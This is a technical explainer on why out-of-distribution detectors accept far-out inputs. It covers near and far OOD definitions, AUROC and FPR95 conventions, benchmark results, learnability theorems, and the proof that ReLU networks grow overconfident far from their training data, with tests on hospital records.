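# Why detectors accept far-out-of-distribution inputs, and how combining views helps

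## What counts as far-out-of-distribution data, and how is a detector tested?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on. It is needed because a classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even when none of them fits. An OOD detector computes a numerical score for each input and compares it with a threshold. It then either accepts the input as in-distribution (ID), meaning that it could have come from the same source as the training data, or flags it so that a person or a fallback system can take over. Most of the research concerns images, and the usual motivating uses are medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

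A network that sorts microscope images of colon tissue into six types will assign one of those types even to a handwritten 7, because it has no other possible outputs. A detector should easily reject the digit, since nobody would mistake a numeral for a tissue slide. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Domain Feature Collapse* with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With all six standard detectors they applied to the network, the digits' scores overlapped with those of real slides, so a threshold that accepts 95% of the slides also accepts some digits.

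### From an image to a score

A classifier of this kind works in stages. Many layers of computation turn the image x into a vector z, the activations of the last hidden layer, which researchers call the features. In ResNet-50, the image network in the tissue experiment, z has 2,048 entries. A final linear layer turns the features into logits, one raw score per class:

ℓ = Wz + b

Here W is a matrix of learned weights with one row per class, and b is a list of offsets. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, and the class with the largest of them is the network's answer:

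p_c = exp(ℓ_c) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

Detectors take their scores from different points along this path. The table lists the common scores, each written so that a higher value means the input is more like the training data.

| Detector | Takes its score from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | softmax output | max_c p_c |
| Energy | logits | log Σ_j exp(ℓ_j) |
| k-nearest neighbours (kNN) | features | −‖z − z_(k)‖ |
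| Mahalanobis | features | −min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (z − μ_c) |
| Density model | the input itself | log p(x) |

MSP is the oldest of these for deep networks; Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed it as a baseline in 2016. The energy score uses the same logits but keeps something that MSP discards. Logits of 6, 2 and 1 give a softmax confidence of 0.98 and an energy of 6.02. Lower all three by 5, to 1, −3 and −4, and the confidence stays at 0.98, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, while the energy drops to 1.02. An input that excites no class very much can therefore still have a high MSP. (Many authors write the energy with a minus sign, as physicists do, which turns the ranking round.)

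The distance-based detectors use features instead of logits. The kNN detector stores the features of the training images and measures the distance from the new input's features to the k-th closest of them, z_(k). The Mahalanobis detector summarises each class by its mean, μ_c, and measures the distance to the closest mean. It divides each squared deviation by the variance of the training features in that direction, so a deviation of 2 counts as 1 where the variance is 4 and as 400 where it is 0.01. The matrix V holds these variances and the correlations between directions. A density model is separate from the classifier. It learns, without class labels, to assign a likelihood to each input, and a low likelihood indicates OOD data.

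Each of these gives a view of the input, meaning a source of evidence about it. The logits are one view and the features are another. A density, a second network's features, or the sound recorded alongside a picture can also be views. A view's usefulness depends on which differences between inputs it can reveal. In the six-class tissue network, W has six rows, so the logits respond to at most six directions in the 2,048-dimensional feature space. If an input's features move at right angles to all six, the logits don't change, but the kNN distance may grow a lot. The features are limited too, because no score computed from them can recover a difference that earlier layers have erased.

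### Near and far

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of OOD data in earlier work and proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the second version of a widely used benchmark. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if almost all of its probability lies where the training distribution has practically none. They apply this to inputs and labels jointly. For example, a picture of a car labelled "car" has zero probability in a collection of labelled animals.

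In practice, benchmarks count an image as OOD if its true class is missing from the training classes, so a blurred photograph of a dog is still ID for a classifier trained on dogs. However, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) counts dogs that look very different from the training dogs as OOD, including breeds missing from the training data.

The terms near-OOD and far-OOD add degrees to this yes-or-no distinction, and papers differ more seriously in how they use them. The most common meaning comes from the first version of the *OpenOOD* benchmark (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Near-OOD data has new labels only, while far-OOD data also shows an obvious change of domain, such as a different style or kind of image. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, *OpenOOD* uses other small photographs of objects as near data, and digits, textures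 and outdoor scenes as far data. Which data is far depends on the training set, so for a model trained on digits, the CIFAR-10 photographs are far. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) uses "far" in the same sense, for images with clearly different labels and styles.

This scheme misses the hard case for models like the tissue classifier, a seventh type of tissue. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, call the classifier's training single-domain because all the classes share one visual setting, here tissue under a microscope. Almost any other dataset, including most that a benchmark would list as near, therefore differs in setting as well as in labels. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, named data like this seventh tissue type "adjacent" OOD and built tests for it by withholding some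 of a dataset's own classes from training. They argue that the usual benchmarks, which draw ID and OOD images from separate datasets, let a detector succeed by using features unrelated to the labels.

Labels and style require human judgement, so some researchers prefer to measure a distance. The simplest is the pixel-by-pixel distance between inputs. It doesn't depend on any model, which makes it convenient for theorems, but it tracks visual resemblance poorly. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can produce a large pixel difference even though the content is the same. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) also describes the opposite mismatch, where samples differ little from the rest in pixels but a great deal in the representation a network has learned.

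Others therefore measure distance in feature space. Valdenegro-Toro defines near and far this way. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) do too in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and they add that distance-based detectors catch far-OOD samples easily. This is nearly true by definition, because a detector that measures feature distance will find inputs that are distant in features. The definition also makes an input's status depend on the network. If the tissue classifier places a digit's features among those of its slides, the digit is near-OOD by this measure, however odd it looks to a person. Defining "far" by labels and style is more useful for studying why detectors accept strange inputs, because it doesn't assume that those inputs have distant features.

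Theoretical work uses a stricter definition. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) define far-OOD detection as the case where a gap separates the supports of the two distributions, a support being, roughly, the set of inputs a distribution can produce. Every possible ID input must lie more than a fixed distance τ from every possible OOD input. If the supports merely fail to overlap, OOD inputs may lie arbitrarily close to ID ones, and Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no learning algorithm can then handle every such pair of distributions, however many training examples it draws. With the gap, no OOD input can lie within τ of a training example. A detector that accepts an input exactly when it lies within τ of a training example therefore never accepts an OOD input, and as examples accumulate it comes to accept nearly all the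 ID data. This amounts to a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and its threshold at τ. Using it requires knowing both τ and the space in which to measure it.

These definitions can classify the same data differently. For models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Liu and colleagues treat iNaturalist, a set of photographs of wild species, as near-OOD and cite OpenOOD. OpenOOD v1.5 lists it as far. Each label is consistent with one version of the benchmark. The 2022 version kept iNaturalist separate from its far group, which consisted of textures, handwritten digits and house numbers. For v1.5, released in 2023, Zhang and colleagues judged that ImageNet's classes were so varied that dividing the OOD datasets by meaning was ambiguous. They instead sorted the datasets by how well existing detectors did on them, labelling the harder ones near and the easier ones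 far. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes still list iNaturalist as near. They also list Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, as far from MNIST digits, whereas the first OpenOOD listed it as near.

A result for "far-OOD" data is hard to interpret without knowing how distance was measured. On the ImageNet benchmark of OpenOOD v1.5, the finding that far data is easier to detect results partly from how the benchmark groups datasets into near and far.

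### Threshold, AUROC and FPR95

Whoever deploys a detector has to set its threshold without knowing what OOD inputs will turn up. The usual course is to look only at ID data and choose a threshold that accepts most of it, commonly 95%. A test then measures what happens to OOD data. Suppose that five tissue slides and five digits receive these scores, with higher meaning more ID-like:

- slides: 0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.84, 0.62
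- digits: 0.93, 0.71, 0.55, 0.48, 0.40

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises the ranking without fixing a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. The slide scores higher than the digit in 21 of the 25 possible slide-digit pairs, so the AUROC is 0.84. Perfect separation would give 1, and guessing would give 0.5.

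FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of OOD inputs accepted at the single threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. With only five slides, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold is 0.62. Two of the five digits, scoring 0.93 and 0.71, are accepted, so FPR95 is 40%. FPR95 is sensitive to the few lowest-scoring ID inputs. If the lowest-scoring slide had scored 0.45 instead of 0.62, the threshold would drop to 0.45 and four of the five digits would be accepted. FPR95 would double to 80%, while AUROC would fall only from 0.84 to 0.76.

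Suppose instead that the digits score 0.99, 0.97, 0.96, 0.88 and 0.70, while the slides keep their original scores. The slide scores higher in 9 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.36. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rate OOD inputs as more typical than in-distribution ones. At the threshold of 0.62, it accepts every digit. Reversing the sign of the score would raise the AUROC to 0.64, but it would also lower the AUROC for the first set of digits from 0.84 to 0.16, so it helps only if one knows beforehand which kind of OOD data to expect.

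Published FPR95 figures are comparable only if they use the same convention, and papers differ in which class they call "positive". *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) takes ID inputs as positive, so a false positive is an accepted OOD input, as in the definition above. The first OpenOOD and the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) define the measure the same way. OpenOOD v1.5 makes OOD inputs the positive class. Under that convention, which Yang and colleagues spell out in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, the threshold has to catch 95% of the OOD data, and the error rate is the share of ID inputs that it also flags. For the first ten scores this gives 60% instead of 40%, since a threshold that catches all five digits also rejects three slides. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, mixes the two conventions, calling OOD data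 positive but setting the threshold by 95% of the ID data. AUROC is the same whichever class is positive, because swapping the classes and reversing the score together leave every pair in the same order.

For example, the abstract of *Domain Feature Collapse* gives an FPR95 of 53% on MNIST for the tissue experiment, but in the detailed results 53% is the MSP detector's average over eight OOD datasets, and its figure for MNIST alone is 38.2%. Yang and colleagues computed this figure with OpenOOD's evaluation code, so it most likely follows the version 1.5 convention and means that the detector would have to reject 38.2% of real slides to catch 95% of the digits. It could instead mean that the detector accepts 38.2% of the digits when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the slides. Either way, the detector accepts at least 5% of the digits at that threshold.

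## Is distant data harder to detect than data close to the training set?

On most image benchmarks, detectors separate far-OOD data from ID data more reliably than they do near-OOD data. Zhang and colleagues found this in 2023 for most of the detectors they tested, and results from newer networks are consistent with it. In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) ran 18 detectors on three ImageNet-trained networks, and AUROC was higher for far data than for near data in 51 of the 54 combinations.

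The table gives the AUROC of four detectors on near data, then on far data. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, a newer type of image network than ResNet-50.

| Training data | Source | MSP | Energy | kNN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Zhang and colleagues | 0.88 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.91 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.84 → 0.90 |
| ImageNet (ViT-B/16) | Shin and Kim | 0.74 → 0.86 | 0.62 → 0.79 | 0.74 → 0.91 | 0.79 → 0.93 |
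| Tumour tissue | *OpenMIBOOD* | 0.56 → 0.81 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.62 → 0.90 | 0.63 → 0.91 |
| Brain scans | *OpenMIBOOD* | 0.54 → 0.78 | 0.49 → 0.70 | 0.98 → 1.00 | 0.96 → 1.00 |
| Endoscopy | *OpenMIBOOD* | 0.50 → 0.33 | 0.40 → 0.34 | 0.55 → 0.38 | 0.76 → 0.51 |

The ImageNet row partly reflects the benchmark's design, since Zhang and colleagues grouped its datasets by difficulty. The other rows group datasets by image content. Far data is still easier to detect in three of those four rows, although the difference on CIFAR-10 is only 0.02 to 0.06. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the difference disappears for some detectors. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.80 on near data and 0.78 on far data for MSP, and 0.81 and 0.80 for the energy score.

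### Why near data is hard

A classifier learns features that tell its own classes apart, and an object from a similar but unknown class often has many of the same features. CIFAR-10 has a class for trucks but none for buses. A bus has wheels, windows and a boxy body, so it can raise the truck logit almost as much as a truck does. A close-up of woven cloth has none of these parts and is more likely to leave every logit low. According to Shin and Kim, near-OOD inputs generally activate the characteristic features of their predicted class much as ID inputs do, while far-OOD inputs mostly do not.

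Their experiments support the first half of this explanation. For each class, they picked the 16 directions in feature space that its training images activate most strongly. They then measured how unusual an input's position along those directions was, compared with training images of the class the network predicted. On ResNet-50, adding this measurement to a strong version of the Mahalanobis detector raised its near-OOD AUROC from 0.747 to 0.782. Using 16 random directions instead gave 0.745, no better than the detector alone. So near-OOD inputs differ from ID inputs along the directions a class's training images activate most strongly, but the difference is small, and a detector can pick it up only by accounting for how that class normally varies.

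The second half fits some far data less well. On transformer networks, the new measurement alone reached an AUROC of about 0.89 on iNaturalist but only 0.74 to 0.78 on textures, although the benchmark counts both as far. Shin and Kim's explanation is that texture images lack objects and scenes, and therefore deviate little along the predicted class's directions.

Near data also lacks many of the incidental differences that make far data easier to detect. In the tumour benchmark in *OpenMIBOOD*, for example, the network learned to recognise dividing cells in one type of tumour, and the near data comes from other tumour types. One of the 24 detectors computes Mahalanobis distances at several layers, including early ones that respond to colours and edges. It reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the five near datasets whose slides came from different scanners or staining procedures, but only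 0.72 and 0.74 on the two that shared the training slides' scanner, laboratory and stain. A detector can thus do very well on distant data by responding to a change of scanner or stain, without detecting that the cells themselves are unfamiliar.

The best detector can change with distance because near and far inputs differ from ID data in different ways. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) sorted OOD datasets into near, mid and far without using detector performance. They clustered the datasets by distances measured in the feature space of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. For a convolutional network trained from scratch, logit-based scores such as energy were among the best on near data, while detectors that use the geometry of the features did better on mid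 and far data.

They also found fewer detectors statistically tied for first place as distance grew, and they call the more distant settings harder. However, their tests rank detectors against one another on the same data. A smaller group of winners means that the choice of detector matters more, but the error rate could still be lower. For a transformer that they fine-tuned from a pretrained model, they judged mid and far data about equally difficult.

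### A benchmark where far data is harder

The endoscopy benchmark in *OpenMIBOOD* is the clearest exception. Its network learned to identify the surgical instrument in video frames of gallbladder operations, with an extra class for frames with no instrument. The near data shows gallbladder surgery with other instruments, bowel surgery, and robotic kidney surgery on pigs. The far data shows polyps inside the bowel and cataract operations on the eye. Of the 24 detectors, 19 had a lower AUROC on the far data than on the near data. Eighteen of the 24 fell below 0.5 on the far data, so they tended to rate polyps and eyes as more typical than new frames of gallbladder surgery.

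At a practical threshold the result is just as bad. To catch 95% of the polyp images, MSP would have to flag 94% of the ordinary frames as well. (The benchmark's mixed definition of FPR95 leaves the reading open, but the published values are multiples of 1/427, and the ID test set has 427 frames, so they must be shares of ID frames.)

Results for individual datasets are less orderly than the two group averages. The energy score's lowest AUROC across the five datasets is 0.14, on the pig operations, which belong to the near group. On frames it labelled "grasper", the network's mean confidence was 94% for the pig operations and 79% for ID data. Its features for the pig operations also cluster around those of the grasper class. The same mechanism makes near data hard to detect elsewhere, but its effect is extreme here.

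Detection fails on the polyp images for a different reason. The network assigned them to its no-instrument class with higher scores than it gave to ID frames. Only 10 of the 1,000 polyp images contain an instrument, so that label is nearly always correct. A class defined by the absence of something can fit almost any picture. This choice of classes probably explains part of the reversal, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because the cataract videos include 21 kinds of eye instrument and MSP still scores only 0.37 on them.

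The benchmark's developers tuned the detectors' settings on near-OOD images, which may have favoured near data. However, MSP has no settings to tune, and its AUROC still falls from 0.50 on near data to 0.33 on far data. More seriously, the result comes from one trained network, and all the ID test frames come from a single operation. The far images are easy to tell apart from the ID images, since the detector that uses several layers reaches 0.985 on the far data.

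### Four meanings of "harder"

People who say that far data is harder may be making any of four claims, and the evidence for them differs.

Most detectors rank far data no worse than near data on most image benchmarks, as measured directly by AUROC. The exceptions are the endoscopy results, some of the CIFAR-100 results, and a few combinations of detector and network. For example, the AUROC of GradNorm, which scores an input by the size of a gradient in the last layer, fell from 0.48 on near data to 0.35 on far data with one of Shin and Kim's transformers. Single-domain training can also make feature-distance detectors miss distant inputs, and density models can rate unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones.

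ReLU networks, whose functions are piecewise linear, can become more confident as an input's values grow without limit, and researchers have seen confidence rise with distance from the training data in networks trained on hospital records. This doesn't contradict the benchmark results, because pixel values have a fixed range, so a photograph of a texture is far from the training data in content without being numerically extreme. A network may be less confident on every far-OOD photograph in a benchmark than on its ID data and still become very confident on an input with enormous values.

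**Detectors make errors that no person would make.** This is often true, but it compares detectors with people, not far data with near data. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the results in *OpenMIBOOD* imply that MSP must flag 61% of ordinary photographs to catch 95% of texture images, which are far data. The figure is 57% for NINCO, a hand-checked set of objects from classes outside ImageNet that counts as near data. Textures are easier to detect than NINCO by AUROC (0.82 against 0.80), but slightly harder when the detector must catch 95% of them. So a detector can do better on far data than on near data and still be too unreliable to use on either.

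**The far region of a high-dimensional input space is too large to sample.** A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each with 256 possible levels, which allows about 10^7398 different images. In a space of d dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2^d, so nearly all the volume lies far out. Zhang and colleagues use four datasets to represent far data for CIFAR-10. A high average AUROC on these is good evidence that a detector works on digits, house numbers, textures and scenes, but weaker evidence that it works on anything else.

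Training a classifier on OOD images can also improve near-OOD detection while making far-OOD detection worse. Outlier exposure shows the classifier sample OOD images during training so that it learns to be unsure about them. Zhang and colleagues tried it on a network for 200 of the ImageNet classes, using images from the other 800 as the samples. Compared with MSP on an ordinary network, near-OOD AUROC rose from 0.833 to 0.848, but far-OOD AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.890. The samples were photographs of objects, like most of the near data, and what the network learned from them did not carry over to the far group as a whole.

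A detector that accepts only inputs close to its training examples rejects everything else without needing to train on any of it, so the size of the region far from the training data doesn't by itself make detection impossible.

### What the learnability theorems prove

Garov and Chaudhuri's detector works this way, accepting any input within τ of a training example. If the gap between ID and OOD data is wider than τ, the detector never accepts an OOD input, so the open question is how many ID examples it needs to avoid rejecting too much ID data.

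They measure error as a weighted average. If a share α of the inputs at test time is OOD, then

R = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out

where R_in is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly rejects and R_out is the share of OOD inputs that it wrongly accepts. A learner must bring R within ε of the best achievable value, with probability at least 1 − δ. Both definitions of learning use this requirement, and they differ in what one can know about the amount of data in advance:

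- *Uniform* learning means that a single number of examples, N(ε, δ), is enough for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration. One could work out the size of the training set before seeing any data.
- *Non-uniform* learning means that the learner eventually stops and meets the same requirement, but the number of examples may depend on the distribution. No size fixed beforehand is enough for all of them.

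If τ is known, the gap guarantees non-uniform learning but not uniform learning, because the ID data may be scattered over any number of separate places. Suppose it is spread evenly over a million points, each more than τ from the others. 10,000 training examples cover at most 10,000 of these points, so the detector still rejects at least 99% of ID inputs. A learner could also accept some places not covered by the training examples, but in another problem with the same examples, the OOD data could lie there.

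Uniform learning becomes possible if the ID data also fits within a known diameter R, because a finite number of balls of radius τ then covers it. Comparing volumes shows that covering a ball of diameter R in n dimensions takes at least (R/2τ)^n of these smaller balls, which is ten billion when R = 20τ and n = 10. Real images fill far less of their space than this worst case assumes. That may be why detectors work with ordinary training sets, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

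If the only assumption is that the in-distribution and OOD supports don't overlap, no learner can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for every pair of distributions, where α is the fraction of inputs that are OOD. When α is 10%, this limit is 9%, while accepting every input gives an error of 10%.

Near-OOD detection becomes learnable again if one of the two densities is smooth to a known degree. A Hölder condition expresses this by limiting how much the density f can change over a given distance:

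|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C‖x − y‖^γ

Suppose the ID density satisfies this condition. The density is zero wherever OOD data can occur and must rise gradually from there, so little ID data can lie close to the border. A learner can then reject everything near the border while wrongly rejecting little ID data. As with the gap, this gives non-uniform learning in general and uniform learning when the ID data has a bounded diameter.

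These theorems show that a suitable detector exists under their assumptions, but they don't cover the detectors in the table. MSP and energy don't measure distance to the training data. The kNN detector is closer to the theoretical one, but it measures distance between features, and an image far from the training images can have features close to theirs.

The threshold also differs, because nobody knows τ and practitioners use the 95% rule instead. Suppose the gap is 3, but 5% of new ID inputs lie more than 5 from their nearest training example. The 95% rule then sets a nearest-neighbour detector's threshold at 5, so it accepts an OOD input at distance 4. The detector in the theorem would reject that input, but it would also reject every ID input more than 3 from its nearest training example. Only more training data would reduce those false alarms.

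## Why can a network grow more confident as an input moves away?

The detector in Garov and Chaudhuri's theorems rejects distant inputs because it measures their distance from the training data. Softmax confidence depends on how much the largest logit exceeds the others, and in many networks that gap keeps widening as an input moves away from the data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in almost every direction for classifiers built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and the input itself otherwise.

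### The proof

At any given input, each hidden unit of such a network is either on, passing its value forward, or off, passing forward a zero. As long as no unit switches, every layer just multiplies by fixed weights and adds fixed offsets. The whole network then does the same, so the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

ℓ(x) = Ax + a

The matrix A has one row per class. When a unit switches on or off, the values of A and a change. Inputs that share an on/off pattern form a region with flat sides, and a network with N hidden units has at most 2^N such regions. Convolutions, residual connections and pooling all fit this description.

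A network with one input x and two hidden units shows the effect. Suppose the logit of class 1 is max(0, x − 1) and the logit of class 2 is max(0, 3 − x). The units switch on or off at x = 1 and x = 3, which divides the input line into three regions. At x = 3, class 1 leads by 2, which gives a confidence of 88%. Beyond 3, the second unit stays off while the first logit keeps rising, so the lead is x − 1. At x = 11 the lead is 10 and the confidence is 99.995%, even if no training example lay beyond 4.

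For the general case, we multiply any input x by a scale factor α. (In the learnability theorems, α instead means the share of OOD inputs.) As α grows, αx moves along a ray from the origin.

The ray eventually stays in one region. Every region is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, so the ray cannot leave a region and return to it later. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray can change regions only finitely many times. A and a are therefore constant beyond some value of α.

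Within that last region, the logit of class c is

ℓ_c(αx) = αs_c + a_c, where s_c = A_c · x

so s_c is the slope of the logit along the ray. If class k has the largest slope, its lead over class c is α(s_k − s_c) + (a_k − a_c). The second part is fixed and the first grows without limit. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(ℓ_k) gives the confidence in class k:

p_k = 1 / (1 + Σ_{c≠k} exp(−[α(s_k − s_c) + a_k − a_c]))

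Each term of the sum shrinks to zero, so p_k tends to 1.

With two classes and a lead of 0.2α, the confidence is 55% at α = 1, 88% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 50. Confidence can also fall before it rises. If class k starts 4 behind, its lead is 0.2α − 4. Confidence in the other class is then 88% at α = 10, the two classes tie at α = 20, and confidence in class k reaches 99.995% at α = 70. The theorem covers only the limit as α grows, so a detector may well catch the input at intermediate values of α.

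Hein and colleagues tested how far an input has to move in practice by multiplying images of random noise by growing factors until the network was 99.9% confident. Over 10,000 images, the median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range, so the theorem does not apply directly to real images.

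### The condition on identical rows, and why temperature does not help

If two classes have the same row in A, their logits rise at the same rate and the gap between them stays fixed. If those two classes have the highest logits and equal offsets, each ends up with a probability of 50%. The theorem therefore assumes that no region's matrix has two identical rows. Even then, two slopes can be equal for a particular x, but only if x is perpendicular to the difference between the two rows. Such inputs form a set of zero volume, which is why the theorem holds for "almost" every direction.

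Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it. One can build such a network by hand. ReLU units can compute max(0, 1 − |x|), since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and this function is zero whenever |x| ≥ 1. If all of a network's features were like this, A would be all zeros far from the data and the logits would stop changing. There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to make every feature zero in every direction. Radial-basis networks do have this property by design because their units respond only near stored points, so the problem comes from the architecture rather than from classification itself.

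Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides all the logits by a constant T, usually chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on ID data. This also divides the slopes by T, but doesn't change which slope is largest. With T = 10, a lead of 0.2α becomes 0.02α, so confidence still reaches 99.995%, but at α = 500 instead of 50. In a network with two classes, confidence depends only on the size of the gap between the two logits. Dividing every gap by T preserves their order, so temperature scaling cannot change which of two inputs has the higher confidence, and AUROC stays the same apart from rounding.

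### Other scores along the same ray

The proof concerns differences between logits, but the energy score also depends on their level. Far along a ray, the score is almost equal to the largest logit, αs_k + a_k, so it rises if the largest slope is positive and falls if all the slopes are negative. The table compares two networks with two classes and no offsets. Their confidence is identical because the two slopes in each network differ by 0.2.

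| α | Softmax confidence, both networks | Energy, slopes 0.3 and 0.1 | Energy, slopes −0.1 and −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 88% | 3.13 | −0.87 |
| 50 | 99.995% | 15.00 | −5.00 |

In the first network, the energy score makes the same mistake as softmax confidence. In the second, it falls steadily and flags the input.

The first case is probably more common in networks with two classes. Each step of gradient descent on the usual training loss changes the two rows of the final weight matrix W by equal and opposite amounts. After long training, the rows are roughly opposite, so the two slopes are also roughly opposite and the larger one is positive.

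Whenever the theorem drives confidence to 1, the Euclidean distance from the input's features to those of any training example grows without limit, so a kNN detector will eventually flag the input. The hidden layers are piecewise linear too, so in the last region the features are z = αu + v, with fixed vectors u and v. If u is not zero, the distance from z to any training example's features grows in proportion to α. The logit slopes are the entries of Wu, so if u were zero, all the slopes would be zero and no logit would outgrow the others. The Mahalanobis score falls even faster than the kNN score because it squares the deviations.

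This protection depends on the length of the feature vector. As α grows, αu dominates v, so the direction of z approaches that of u. Suppose a class's training features lie near (3, 1), and an input's features are α(0.3, 0.1) + (0, 1). At α = 10 they are (3, 2), which is 1 away from the class. At α = 1,000 they are (300, 101), which is 313 away. But the cosine of the angle between the input's features and (3, 1) rises from 0.965 to above 0.99999, so a detector that compares only directions would rate the second input as more typical. Some detectors in regular use compare only directions. For example, the kNN detector, as Yiyou Sun and colleagues introduced it in 2022, first divides each feature vector by its length.

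### Hospital records with one corrupted value

Hospital records are a good way to test the theorem because a faulty sensor or a typing error can produce a number of any size. Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data*, trained models to predict from the first 48 hours of intensive-care data whether a patient would die in hospital. They then multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10 or 1,000 in all the test records, and repeated this for 30 features. An ensemble of five neural networks was, on average, more certain about the records after this change. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it, flagged the corrupted records because it reconstructed them poorly.

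When the test was repeated on records of bank customers, an ensemble of logistic regressions had an extremely low AUROC, as we would expect from the theorem's reasoning. A logistic regression has no hidden units, so the entire input space is one region, and an input doesn't have to cross a boundary before the gap begins to grow.

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) extended the experiment. They used records of 21,139 intensive-care stays at one Boston hospital, from MIMIC-III, and 38,072 stays at many American hospitals, from eICU. About 13% of the patients in each dataset died. They computed 588 features from 14 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure. Each feature was a statistic, such as the mean or maximum, over part of a 48-hour period.

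The study compared ten models. The single classifiers were a logistic regression, a ReLU network and the same network with recalibrated outputs. Two other models were approximately Bayesian, meaning they average predictions over many plausible settings of the weights. Monte Carlo dropout does this by switching off random units on each pass, and Bayes-by-Backprop by learning a distribution for every weight. The three ensembles were an ordinary one, one whose members trained on different samples of the data, and an "anchored" one, in which training pulls each member's weights towards its own random starting point. An autoencoder and probabilistic principal component analysis, a simple density model, served as comparisons. The test multiplied one feature at a time by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, and repeated this for 100 randomly chosen features at each factor.

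A good detector's AUROC should rise with the factor, but for most of the classifiers it fell to well below 0.5, whichever uncertainty measure Ulmer and colleagues used. The theorem explains this drop, since confidence approaches 1 on corrupted records but stays below 1 on ordinary ones. The ranking therefore tends towards a complete reversal, with every corrupted record rated more certain than every ordinary one.

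The autoencoder, the density model, the anchored ensemble and Bayes-by-Backprop did not fail in this way. But the Bayes-by-Backprop result is weak evidence for Bayesian methods, because the model predicted deaths on MIMIC-III with an AUROC of only 0.63, against 0.85 for the ordinary network. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that it seemed uncertain about corrupted records because it had not learned the task properly. The anchored ensemble predicted deaths almost as well as the ordinary network, with an AUROC of 0.84.

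Growing confidence may not be an error here. Meijerink and colleagues point out that if risk rises with body temperature, a prediction of near-certain death at 100 °C is reasonable, even though the temperature is impossible. They also note that one could deal with such values before they reach the model. A simple range check would catch a temperature of 3,700 °C. But a user can't tell from the high confidence that a value is impossible, and range checks on individual features miss records whose values are ordinary separately but strange in combination.

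The corrupted records are also artificial. When Ulmer and colleagues left real groups of patients out of the training data and tested on them, both confidence and the density models mostly failed to separate these patients from the rest. The exception was newborns, whose features differed most from those of the training patients.

### Ensembles and dropout

The poor results for ensembles are surprising because separately trained networks should disagree about inputs none of them has seen. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) explains these results with a version of the theorem for a single growing feature. Multiplying only the d-th feature by α also moves the input along a straight line, so the argument about regions still applies. The slope of class c is now the d-th entry of its row in A, multiplied by the feature's original value. If that value isn't zero and no two classes have the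 same d-th entry, confidence again tends to 1 as α grows.

Now take K ReLU networks, which may be the members of an ensemble or passes through one network with different units switched off. Each has its own regions, and each eventually stays in one of them. From then on, its logits change linearly with α, so its softmax output approaches a fixed limit. The average of K outputs that each approach a limit approaches one too, and so does any measure of uncertainty computed continuously from them. Ulmer and Cinà prove this for four measures:

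- the largest class probability
- the variance of the class probabilities across the networks
- the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is zero when all the probability is on one class and greatest when all classes are equally likely
- the mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual ones, and so measures disagreement

Their proof shows that small changes to any feature, not only the scaled one, stop affecting the score. To prove this, they assume that A has no zero entries in any network's last region, so every feature affects every logit. In a toy problem with two-dimensional data, the assumption failed at about 6% of the points they plotted.

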